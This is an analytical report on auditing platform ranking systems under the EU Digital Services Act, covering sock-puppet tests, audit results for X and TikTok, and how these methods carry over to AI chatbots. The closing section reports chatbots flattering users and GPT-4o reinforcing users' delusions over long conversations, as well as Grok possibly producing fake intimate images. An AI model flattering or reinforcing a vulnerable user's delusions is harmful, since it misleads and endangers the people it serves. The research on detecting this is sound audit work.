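The company influences the standard it must meet, because the auditor bases the criteria for each duty on the company's own benchmarks. For Article 38, a benchmark that only requires the option to appear in the settings menu is much weaker than one that requires personal data to have no effect on the feed. An auditor who finds the benchmark too weak can comment on it and still give a positive conclusion. This could lead to the "circular validation" that Solarova and colleagues warn about, although a careful auditor can refuse to pass a company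 on a benchmark that doesn't match the law.

### When the auditor has to test an algorithm

The regulation defines a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems", which would clearly include running sock-puppet accounts. The alternative is a "substantive analytical procedure", in which the auditor draws conclusions from information such as documents, logs or descriptions of how a system works.

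For every duty, the auditor must at least test the company's internal controls and analyse whether the company complied. The auditor can test the controls without looking at what the ranking algorithm puts in a feed, for example by picking 30 software updates and checking whether engineers completed the required review of each one.

The auditor has to test compliance directly only if it has reasonable doubts or considers a test necessary. The recitals are stronger, and one states that methods for auditing algorithms "should include tests". In EU law, recitals help to interpret a regulation but can't override its articles, so an auditor who is satisfied with the documents has a reasonable argument for not testing the ranking itself. A critic could reply that documents are rarely enough for reasonable assurance about something as complicated as a personalised feed.

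Reasonable doubts can come from the auditor's own scepticism, events during the audit, or outside evidence. The regulation's examples of outside evidence include guidance from the Commission and the yearly reports of the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators that the Commission chairs. The examples don't include academic audits, but the list is open-ended.

Academic findings can also reach the auditor indirectly. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published its second report on systemic risks in July. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, the report draws on independent research and civil society contributions as well as the companies' own documents. If the Board included a sock-puppet study's finding that a feed promoted harmful videos, an auditor would struggle to argue that there was no reason for doubt.

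The rules also define a "misstatement" to include any error or omission, deliberate or not, in the test environment a company gives its auditor. The auditor therefore has to consider whether that environment matches the live service, and could check by repeating a test there.

Auditors who use a sample must choose its size and method without interference from the company, and justify both in the report. The sample has to represent the whole audit period and take account of personalisation, groups such as minors, and changes to the service. The recitals suggest sampling separately from each group that personalisation creates, or stating the margin of error and why it is acceptable.

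The audit report must also describe the methods the auditor planned before starting and any later changes to them, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient test.

### What a test of Article 38 could look like

If a video platform offers a feed without profiling, an account's past behaviour should not affect what that feed shows. An auditor can test this on the live service with new accounts that the company doesn't know about.

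The auditor first lists every ranking system on the platform, since Article 38 applies to each one. The main feed may have an option without profiling while the search results or suggested accounts do not. To make the list, the auditor can use the company's documents and compare them with what appears on the screen.

For the main feed, the auditor creates two kinds of account pairs. In a same-history pair, both accounts have watched the same videos. In a different-history pair, one has watched football videos and the other cookery videos. Both accounts in a pair have the same language, location and device, and follow the same accounts. The auditor keeps the followed accounts the same because a feed could legitimately show posts from accounts a user follows without using those follows to predict the user's interests.

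The auditor then checks that the platform has detected the accounts' interests. With profiling on, pairs of accounts with different histories should have much less in common than pairs with the same history.

Next, the auditor turns profiling off on every account and records the first 50 videos shown to each account, checking both accounts in a pair at the same moment. Even pairs with the same history will differ a little, so the auditor tests whether pairs with different histories differ more. The auditor might set the materiality threshold at three percentage points of overlap, or 1.5 videos out of 50.

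The threshold determines how many accounts the auditor needs. If the overlap typically varies by about 8 points from pair to pair (its standard deviation), the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two kinds, with *n* pairs of each, is

1.96 × √(8²/*n* + 8²/*n*)

Fifty pairs of each kind give a margin of 3.1 points, which is too wide for a three-point threshold. With 250 pairs of each kind, the margin falls to 1.4 points. This requires 1,000 accounts, slightly fewer than the 1,120 that Morosini and colleagues ran on X.

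Suppose the same-history pairs have 81% of their videos in common and the different-history pairs 80%. The difference is one point, with a range from −0.4 to 2.4 points. The whole range is below the threshold, so the result supports a positive conclusion. With only 50 pairs of each kind, the same difference would have a range from −2.1 to 4.1 points, and the auditor couldn't rule out a material breach. If the different-history pairs had only 70% in common, the option would almost certainly be using the accounts' histories.

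An outside researcher could do nearly all of this, but the statutory auditor can also ask for the list of data that the ranking software receives when profiling is off. The experiment varied only what the accounts had watched, so it could easily miss the use of other data, such as age or past purchases. The list would show whether the software receives such data, and the auditor could then create accounts that differ in age. The auditor can also check server logs for a random sample of real users who turned profiling off.

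A good result in March doesn't cover the whole year, so the auditor should repeat the test after major updates. The tests should also include the phone app, several countries and accounts for minors. If the option failed for two months and then worked again, the report would have to record the failure. The auditor would also check that the option is easy to find, because Article 27 requires this and a comparison of feeds can't show it.

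### Access for researchers

Vetted researchers need a regulator's approval rather than a contract with the company. Under Article 40(8), they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and be able to protect the data they request. They must also show that they need the data and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

Researchers apply for data to the regulator in the country where the company is established, or through the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment. If the regulator in the company's country approves, the company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because providing it would endanger security or trade secrets. With its request, it must propose another way to provide the data or suggest other data that would serve the purpose, so it can't simply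 refuse. The regulator then has another 15 days to decide.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, sets out the technical conditions and procedures for this access. It created an online portal, run by the European Commission, for applications and for messages between researchers, companies and regulators. It also covers data formats and documentation, which could help researchers see what a dataset leaves out.

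A vetted researcher could ask for a sample of records of the posts that the ranking showed to each user, which the official interfaces usually lack. But the research must help to understand systemic risks in the EU or to assess the measures against them. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* describes systemic risk as the foundation for access requests. A researcher who wanted the records only to check compliance with Article 38 would probably have to connect the request to such a risk, for example by studying whether the option without profiling reduces teenagers' exposure to harmful videos.

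Under Article 40(12), researchers can get data that is already public on a very large service without a regulator vetting them first. They don't have to belong to a research organisation, so staff of a non-profit group can qualify. They must meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and need, and may use the data only to study systemic risks. The company must provide access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Real-time access helps researchers record posts before they disappear.

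### The Commission's own powers

The Commission can inspect the company and demand data and explanations of its ranking systems, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's auditor. It can also demand information from the auditor, who may therefore have to defend the audit.

The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. It can interview people who agree to talk, and during an inspection it can question staff and copy records. It can also order a company to keep documents and appoint outside experts to help. Those experts could run the Article 38 test with both sock-puppet accounts and server logs, and the company would not choose them or pay them directly.

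The European Commission's audit regulation describes audits as only one source of information for regulators. A positive audit opinion therefore doesn't protect a company from a finding that it broke the law, which can lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has stronger powers than any auditor, but it can choose when to use them, whereas the audits must take place every year.

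### The law in December 2026

The DSA is still in force, according to the official law database EUR-Lex (2026). The latest correction to its text, from March 2026, doesn't affect the English version.

In November 2025 the Commission published a first, narrow review of how it designates very large services and how the DSA fits with other EU laws. The Commission considered the threshold of 45 million users suitable, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, a summary by UKE, the Polish communications regulator. In January 2026 the Commission told members of the European Parliament that the DSA had had a "significant impact" but that compliance was still unsatisfactory (Tar, 2026, *Digital rulebook wins flagged by EU Commission as pressure rises*).

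The Commission is now carrying out a broader evaluation, which it aims to finish by November 2027. On 4 December 2026 it invited companies, researchers, civil society groups and the public to submit evidence by 22 January 2027. The announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, lists some of the provisions under review, such as those on complaints and codes of conduct. The list isn't exhaustive and doesn't mention audits, risk assessments or access for researchers, but people with experience of these can still respond.

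The Commission could also change the audit rules without a new law. Its power to adopt these regulations runs until November 2027, then renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It could use that power to require a behavioural test of every ranking system, whether or not the auditor has doubts.

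## What have the audits under the Act found, and what have they missed?

The audits required by the Act have found many breaches of procedural rules, such as failing to tell people promptly what happened to content they reported. They have revealed much less about what ranking systems show people, because most auditors tested ranking only lightly. Auditors gave no opinion on systemic risks for several services that the European Commission was investigating.

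### Three rounds of reports

Nineteen very large services published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. The accountancy firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits, as Albert notes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The second round, in 2025, produced reports on 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds, but KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in showing progress.

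| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors gave few negative conclusions, but more than 80% of services failed overall because one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the first-round audit of X, lists almost 80 duties. A service that failed 6% of 80 duties would have about five negative conclusions. Readers can therefore learn very little from the overall opinion about how well a service complies.

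In 2025, services most often failed in their duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported and to explain how to challenge those decisions. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of the reports.

There are reasons to doubt the steady improvement that KPMG describes. The three shares for individual duties add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Such duties made up close to a fifth of the total at Facebook, Instagram and the fashion retailer Zalando. The group of audited services also changed, and one of the newcomers, the adult site Stripchat, was the only service to get a fully positive opinion. X received several negative conclusions in 2024 but none in 2025, after it changed its auditor.

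In the second round, auditors no longer gave any negative opinions on the ranking duties in Articles 27 and 38. KPMG still found that platforms explained too little about the weight they gave to different factors. The absence of negative opinions could mean that the platforms had fixed their problems, or that the tests were too weak to find them.

### How auditors tested ranking

In the first round, auditors used very different methods to check whether services gave users the required control over ranking, including an option without profiling. Solarova and colleagues compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* adds details about Pinterest, Snapchat and X.

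| Service | Auditor | How the auditor checked users' control over ranking |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, and inspected code |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach |
| Pinterest | EY | Inspected code and documents to confirm that opting out of profiling affected the ranking |
| Snapchat | EY | Inspected code to confirm that the ranking software used the user's choice |
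| TikTok | KPMG | Examined how the options worked, but lacked evidence for the whole year |
| X | FTI Consulting | Reviewed public information and internal documents, and cut back its planned tests |

The check on YouTube came closest to a black-box audit. EY changed the settings, looked at the recommendations, and concluded that the user's choices influenced the ranking. But according to Solarova and colleagues, EY's report doesn't measure how large this influence was. A before-and-after comparison also needs a control account with unchanged settings, because feeds vary even when settings stay the same, as the repeated TikTok audits showed.

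For Facebook and Instagram, the same firm, EY, mainly checked that the controls existed. Its two reports are nearly identical in method and conclusions, although people use the two services differently. Campaign groups had complained that the option without profiling was "non-sticky", meaning that the service didn't keep the user's choice, but Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY didn't mention the problem. An auditor could have found it by choosing the option, closing the app and opening it again.

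KPMG found that the options did change TikTok's ranking. However, it said it couldn't determine whether they had worked throughout the audit period, because it didn't have enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its ranking systems. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted limits like this, while Solarova and colleagues found that other services received positive conclusions despite similar difficulties. An auditor that discloses weak evidence can therefore make its client look worse than a competitor whose auditor doesn't disclose it.

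The companies' own definitions added to the inconsistency. Pinterest told its auditor that a ranking option was "directly and easily accessible" if it first appeared as a pop-up and took one click to select. Snap, which owns Snapchat, defined "easily accessible" as "available to all users", which could describe a setting hidden deep in a menu. TikTok's definition is blacked out in the public report.

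Auditors were equally inconsistent about advertising to minors. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. EY said it had checked "with reasonable accuracy" whether YouTube could distinguish minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures. For Facebook and Instagram, it accepted the age users had entered, so the audit couldn't show whether Meta recognised a 13-year-old who claimed to be 18.

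Solarova and colleagues propose a behavioural test instead. Researchers would run accounts for users aged 14–17 and 18–25 with the same interests for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and count the advertisements that matched those interests. If the minors' accounts didn't receive significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

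That rule could be unfair to the platform, because a small test often fails to detect a real difference. It could also be too lenient, since a platform might profile minors slightly less than adults and pass. Comparing minors with different interests would be better. If teenage accounts with histories of football and make-up videos get the same mix of advertisements, the platform probably isn't using those histories.

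### Paperwork about risk

Ranking also matters for the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks under Articles 34 and 35. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures, such as whether a company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a measure to reduce it. Most opinions were positive or positive with comments, and only X received any negative ones.

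For YouTube, EY inspected the criteria and thresholds Google used to score each risk. Holznagel found no clear sign that EY had questioned the criteria or formed its own view of the risks. The audit could therefore confirm that Google had followed its scoring method without showing that the scores were right.

The auditors' recommendations were similarly cautious. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies for deciding when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. They didn't suggest that any particular feature should have had one. To do that, they would have had to decide what counts as a "critical impact" on the risks.

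EY also stated in its YouTube report that it offered no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel calls this a white flag, because such problems are a reason to examine an algorithm more closely.

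The statement means that a positive opinion on YouTube is not an assurance that its ranking system is safe. It doesn't invalidate EY's conclusions on particular duties, such as its finding that YouTube's settings worked.

### Why auditors stopped when the Commission started

In the first round, auditors issued disclaimers of opinion on the systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was investigating them. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both sets of provisions included duties other than systemic risk, such as protecting minors and giving researchers access to public data.

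The firms were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. In many cases, the group advises auditors not to give a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. Its stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also worry about legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

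The first reason is partly convincing. A formal investigation is a specific sign that contrary evidence may exist, and an auditor who says "compliant" without seeing that evidence could mislead people. But Holznagel notes that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. The need to protect sensitive information would only justify removing it from the public version, and EY said that Facebook had cooperated fully. The law also requires only reasonable assurance, not certainty, and any doubts that an investigation raises are a reason to test more.

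An auditor can give an opinion while making clear that the Commission may decide otherwise. FTI Consulting did this in its audit of X.

### How X replaced a critical auditor

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its systemic-risk duties. FTI began its audit in March 2024. On 12 July 2024, while FTI was still working, the Commission told X that it appeared to have broken the DSA through deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and inadequate data access for researchers, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*.

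FTI finished at the end of August. Its team included former regulators and a machine-learning expert, and it tested some of X's statements against the live service. For example, X had said its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI found the tool worked worldwide. The discrepancy wasn't a breach, but it showed why an auditor should check what a company says. FTI also found that X seemed to enforce its rules differently for verified accounts and accounts with many followers. It could not get enough evidence to decide whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and fairly.

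FTI concluded that X had failed to assess properly how its ranking, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but didn't produce the document. FTI also criticised X's policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", which leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the posts online might also create risk.

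FTI was more critical than the other auditors, but its examination of ranking was limited. It reduced its planned tests of X's ranking duties because the experts its testing team needed weren't available. It based its negative conclusions about systemic risk mainly on gaps in X's analysis and documents, not on measurements of how the feed affected users.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X had some reason to fear doing expensive work that the Commission might later consider wrong, but that fear doesn't explain why it couldn't fill basic gaps, such as the missing assessment of data risks.

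For the second round, X hired BDO. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) dates the new audit to 1 September 2025. BDO followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating X. Its opinions on individual duties were all positive, some with comments, but it gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. EY faced the same problem at Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion.

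On 5 December 2025, days after the second-round reports appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including the duty to give researchers access to public data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that the Commission objected to X's narrow eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight limits on data. It also objected to terms that stopped eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping.

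No auditor in the second round gave any service a negative opinion on data access, so the published audits didn't warn researchers of a failure at X serious enough for a fine. KPMG says that limited testing and open investigations restricted what auditors could conclude. The lack of negative opinions therefore doesn't show that auditors had examined X's access system and approved it.

X later agreed to improve its screening of researchers, provide data faster and free of charge, and state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data. Tech Policy Press reports X has six months to make these changes. An independent auditor will check them, and the European Commission says X must fully implement any recommendations the auditor makes. This is stricter than the ordinary yearly audit, whose recommendations X had been able to reject.

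The fine didn't settle the dispute over systemic risk. That part of the investigation was still open in December 2025, more than a year after FTI had given its negative opinion.

### TikTok's feed and the "rabbit hole" case

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission published a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", which are long runs of similar videos, in this case about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more users interact with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission thinks this repeated exposure can harm users' mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

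KPMG could have examined this risk two years earlier in its first audit, but it gave no opinion on whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks. In the second round, auditors again reached no conclusion on whether several social media services had met these duties.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company itself acknowledges that repeated exposure to "Concentrated Content" can harm users even if each video follows its rules. TikTok's main response was "dispersion", which means spacing out similar videos, but TikTok doesn't specify in the assessment how much repetition it allows.

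TikTok rated the overall risk from online engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It based the lower rating partly on its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But removal figures don't measure this risk, because a teenager could see 50 sad videos in a row that the rules allow. Isola adds that TikTok measured its tools for users by how many people used them rather than by whether they worked.

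An auditor with inside access could have gathered better evidence by drawing a random sample of real sessions from TikTok's logs and counting how often people saw long runs of similar videos. It could also have asked for the results of TikTok's own experiments. Bloomberg reported that an internal TikTok review described a control group of about 10% of users from whom the company had withheld a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, links this to Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old in the control group who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

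If TikTok chose at random which users got the feature, comparing them with everyone else would show how much it reduced repetition. An auditor who checked only that the feature existed would miss both this evidence and the fact that some users didn't have it.

The Commission did much more testing than the published audits describe. Officials told reporters that they had spent two and a half years building tools for such investigations. They obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so that the case would be about repetition rather than failures to remove content.

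The tests showed that dispersion didn't work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. An auditor can't learn how a system behaves from reading a policy. One official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". But the Commission also had internal material that an outside researcher couldn't demand, so this wasn't a pure black-box audit.

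The Commission has sensibly kept its exact testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, but this also prevents independent researchers from checking the work. TikTok can see the Commission's evidence and challenge it. It has called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that they distort how its platform works. The Commission hasn't made a final decision, so TikTok could still persuade the Commission or offer commitments.

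Outside researchers had reported similar behaviour years earlier. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, says the finding closely resembles those of two studies by the human rights group Amnesty International. In some of Amnesty's tests, a child account's feed went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour.

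Amnesty published its first tests in 2023, before the Commission began building its tools, so they may have influenced what officials looked for. But in its public account of the evidence, the Commission mentions only its own tests, TikTok's material and the experts it consulted. Dittmer doesn't claim that the Commission used Amnesty's results either. Amnesty's and the Commission's findings agree, which makes both more believable, but there is no public evidence that outside tests formed part of the case.

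Officials described the case as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major social network's engagement-based ranking. They want TikTok to rely on what users say they want to see, rather than on signals such as how long they watch. This would be a major change to the feed, because watching was the strongest signal Mosnar and colleagues found when they repeated the TikTok audits in 2025.

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

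Enforcement has been slow. According to KPMG, by January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 formal requests for information under the DSA, most often about systemic risks, followed by ranking. It had opened 15 investigations and closed three, one with a fine and two with binding commitments. An audit that tests ranking every year could find problems sooner, even if the Commission then needs years to prove a breach.

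### Pornhub and the 2026 reports

By 1 December 2026, companies had published only some of the third-round reports. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that child safety was the main subject. The Commission had published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compared their practices with them.

Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its whole site. It argued that verification would drive people to less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and found for the second year in a row that Pornhub didn't comply with its duty to protect minors.

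This opinion concerns access to a site, not its ranking, but it shows that an auditor can judge whether a safeguard is adequate. FTI did more than check that Pornhub had considered age verification and written down its reasons. The Commission's guidelines may have made this easier in 2026 by giving companies and auditors something to compare a safeguard with, though FTI had also given a negative opinion the year before.

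In the second negative opinion, FTI could only recommend that Pornhub change its policy, and Pornhub kept it. Only a regulator can make a binding decision in such a disagreement.

The companies' latest risk assessments still contain figures that are hard to interpret. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on TikTok. TikTok labelled nearly all of them if there were 80 million, but missed most of them if there were 500 million. An auditor could estimate the total by having people check a random sample of videos, though AI-generated videos are sometimes hard to recognise.

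In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes it easier to produce fake intimate images, but it mostly discusses images made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, produced such images. Two years earlier, FTI made a similar criticism, saying that X treated its moderation policy as a solution without considering it as a possible source of risk.

### Are auditors too close to their clients?

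Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which auditors depend so much on the platforms they audit that their results become biased. The clearest reason for concern is that X replaced its auditor, FTI, with BDO. X had good reason to expect that BDO would withhold its opinion on the most sensitive duties, because the industry guidance recommended that auditors do so.

Other evidence suggests that auditors don't simply protect their clients. They gave negative overall opinions to 84% of services in the first round, and Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after a negative opinion. Of the 19 services with reports in both of the first two rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Keeping an auditor doesn't prove that the auditor is independent, however, because a firm that expects years of work from a client may become less willing to criticise it.

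The results also depend heavily on how clear each duty is. Auditors often failed companies over late or incomplete notices, which they can check against a definite requirement, but rarely over systemic risks, which have no settled benchmarks. This pattern could appear even if every auditor were completely independent.

The lack of benchmarks still gives companies a lot of influence. In its contract with Meta, EY said it would not give opinions on how to interpret the law, and its report made Meta responsible for defining unclear terms. For example, the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints "without undue delay", which Facebook defined as 72 hours. Holznagel objects that an auditor who accepts such definitions checks compliance with the company's version of the law. He found no case in the Facebook report where EY rejected one of Meta's interpretations.

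Auditors can reasonably reply that a court or regulator should decide what an unclear law means. If each auditor set its own standard, the same platform might pass with one and fail with another. The audit rules also tell auditors to take the company's benchmarks into account. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective, but thinks different interpretations would help people work out what the law requires. FTI did some of this when it used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear, and explained its benchmark.

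Publishing the companies' definitions has been useful in itself. Facebook disclosed that it counts seven violations in a year as "frequent" misuse and then imposes a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly generous to offenders. Now that the threshold is public, people who disagree with it can challenge it.

Clearer standards would help most where the duty is easy to test. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid rules might not suit different platforms or keep up with changing algorithms. No single number could define an acceptable level of systemic risk for both a search engine and a video app. But the Commission could say that an option without profiling must stay on until the user turns it off, which any auditor could then check with a phone.

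## Which outside tests carry over to AI models?

Most of the methods for auditing ranking systems from outside also work on AI models. Paired tests carry over best, because an auditor can send a chatbot two messages that differ by one word and repeat the pair hundreds of times. Estimating how often a chatbot goes wrong is harder, because it writes a new answer every time and somebody has to judge each one. With a search engine, which picks from existing pages, an auditor can label a page once and count how often it appears.

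| Test of a ranking system | Equivalent for a chatbot or agent | Main new difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of search queries | Sample of prompts | Free-form answers need graders |
| Sock-puppet accounts | Simulated users with a persona and a chat history | Each answer depends on the conversation so far |
| Matched profiles | Paired prompts | Answers vary at random, even to identical prompts |
| Repeated snapshots | The same prompts on many dates | A model can change while keeping its name |
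| Donated feeds | Donated chat logs | Chats can be much more private than viewing histories |

### Choosing the prompts

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested how chatbots answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They took the questions from real searches by their audiences, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had produced them.

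The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%) and included missing links and claims that the cited page didn't support. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini raised the total a lot because 76% of its answers had significant problems, compared with about 34% for the other three together.

These figures depend heavily on the questions. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Another set of 30 questions could have given a noticeably different total. Because the 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, they amount to far fewer independent observations, as do 8,000 videos from forty TikTok accounts.

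The broadcasters also began each prompt by asking the assistant to use their own reporting where possible. Few ordinary users would do that, and it may have caused some of the sourcing errors. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between them, but not bias against chatbots in general.

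An auditor who needs more questions can generate them. The Open Data Institute produced more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from the British government's website and used them to test 11 models. This method gives wide coverage and a reference answer for every question, but the questions reflect what the government publishes, which may differ from what citizens ask.

### AI search, the closest relative of a ranking audit

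Google's AI Overviews are language-model summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They used a new browser profile for each search so that search history could not affect the results, and recorded both the Overview and the links below it.

An Overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches. This rate reflects the sample more than it reflects Google, because half of the trending searches concerned sports and only 7.6% were phrased as questions. Overviews appeared for 65% of questions and 9.5% of other searches. At these rates, if half of all searches were questions, the overall rate would be about 37%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) cites an earlier audit of searches about pregnancy and baby care in which Overviews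 appeared 84% of the time.

To check accuracy, Xu's team used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages that the Overview cited. By this check, the cited pages didn't properly support 11% of the claims, though that doesn't mean all of those claims were false. For 4.1%, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed with each other. For the other 7%, the software found nothing on the subject in the text it had retrieved. Some of the missing support may have been in social media posts and videos, which the software didn't retrieve even though YouTube was the most frequently cited site.

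The team had people check 100 of the automatic grader's verdicts, 20 for each of the five labels, and they agreed with 98. Any audit with an automatic grader should include a check like this. But the label "clear", for direct support, covered 85% of all claims, so 20 checks is very few for it. If 5% of the "clear" claims were actually unsupported, the total share of unsupported claims would rise from 11% to about 15%. Auditors should check more verdicts for the labels that cover the most claims.

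The researchers could compare Google's AI Overviews with the links on the first page of results, but an auditor of an ordinary chatbot usually has no such comparison. On average, the sites that Overviews cited had higher credibility ratings than those on the first page. Nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on the first page, so Google seems to choose sources for its Overviews differently from how it ranks links.

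### Paired prompts

The résumé experiments with Emily and Lakisha need very little change for a chatbot. An auditor could ask what salary to request in a job interview, signing half of the messages with each name. Suppose the auditor sends each version 200 times, and the suggested salaries typically vary by $10,000 from answer to answer (their standard deviation). The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two averages is

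1.96 × √(10,000²/200 + 10,000²/200) = $1,960

A gap of $5,000 would be clear evidence that the name matters, but a gap of $1,000 could easily be chance. The result would cover only one question, so the auditor should repeat the test with many jobs and wordings. No employer loses time on a fake applicant, and unlike any pair of human testers, the two messages are identical apart from the name.

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) used paired prompts on a much larger scale during the 2024 US presidential election. The team wrote 573 questions about the election, each in 22 versions, including some that began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". They sent most of the resulting 12,606 prompts to 12 models almost every day from late July to mid-November.

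Every model's answers changed to some extent with the user's description. In the researchers' initial analysis, Google's Gemini models were the most sensitive, followed by Anthropic's Claude models and then OpenAI's GPT models. The team converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how far apart the lists were. This method can process millions of answers, but it doesn't separate harmless differences, such as greeting a Democrat politely before giving the usual facts, from harmful ones, such as giving false facts.

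Some paired prompts let an auditor detect an error without deciding which answer is wrong. To test for flattery, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and paired each post with a version that reverses who was in the wrong. A model that sides with the writer both times must be wrong at least once.

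### Simulated users and long conversations

A sock puppet auditing a chatbot has to hold a conversation, rather than watch and scroll as it would on TikTok. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Kimi K2 to play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and recorded how ChatGPT responded over 20 exchanges. The study ran 14 scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the ChatGPT website and the programming interface (API), for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants scored every reply for behaviour such as flattering the user, reinforcing a delusion, disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

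On the website, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth exchange and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. A test using single questions would have missed this difference, which could matter a great deal to someone whose condition gets worse during a long chat.

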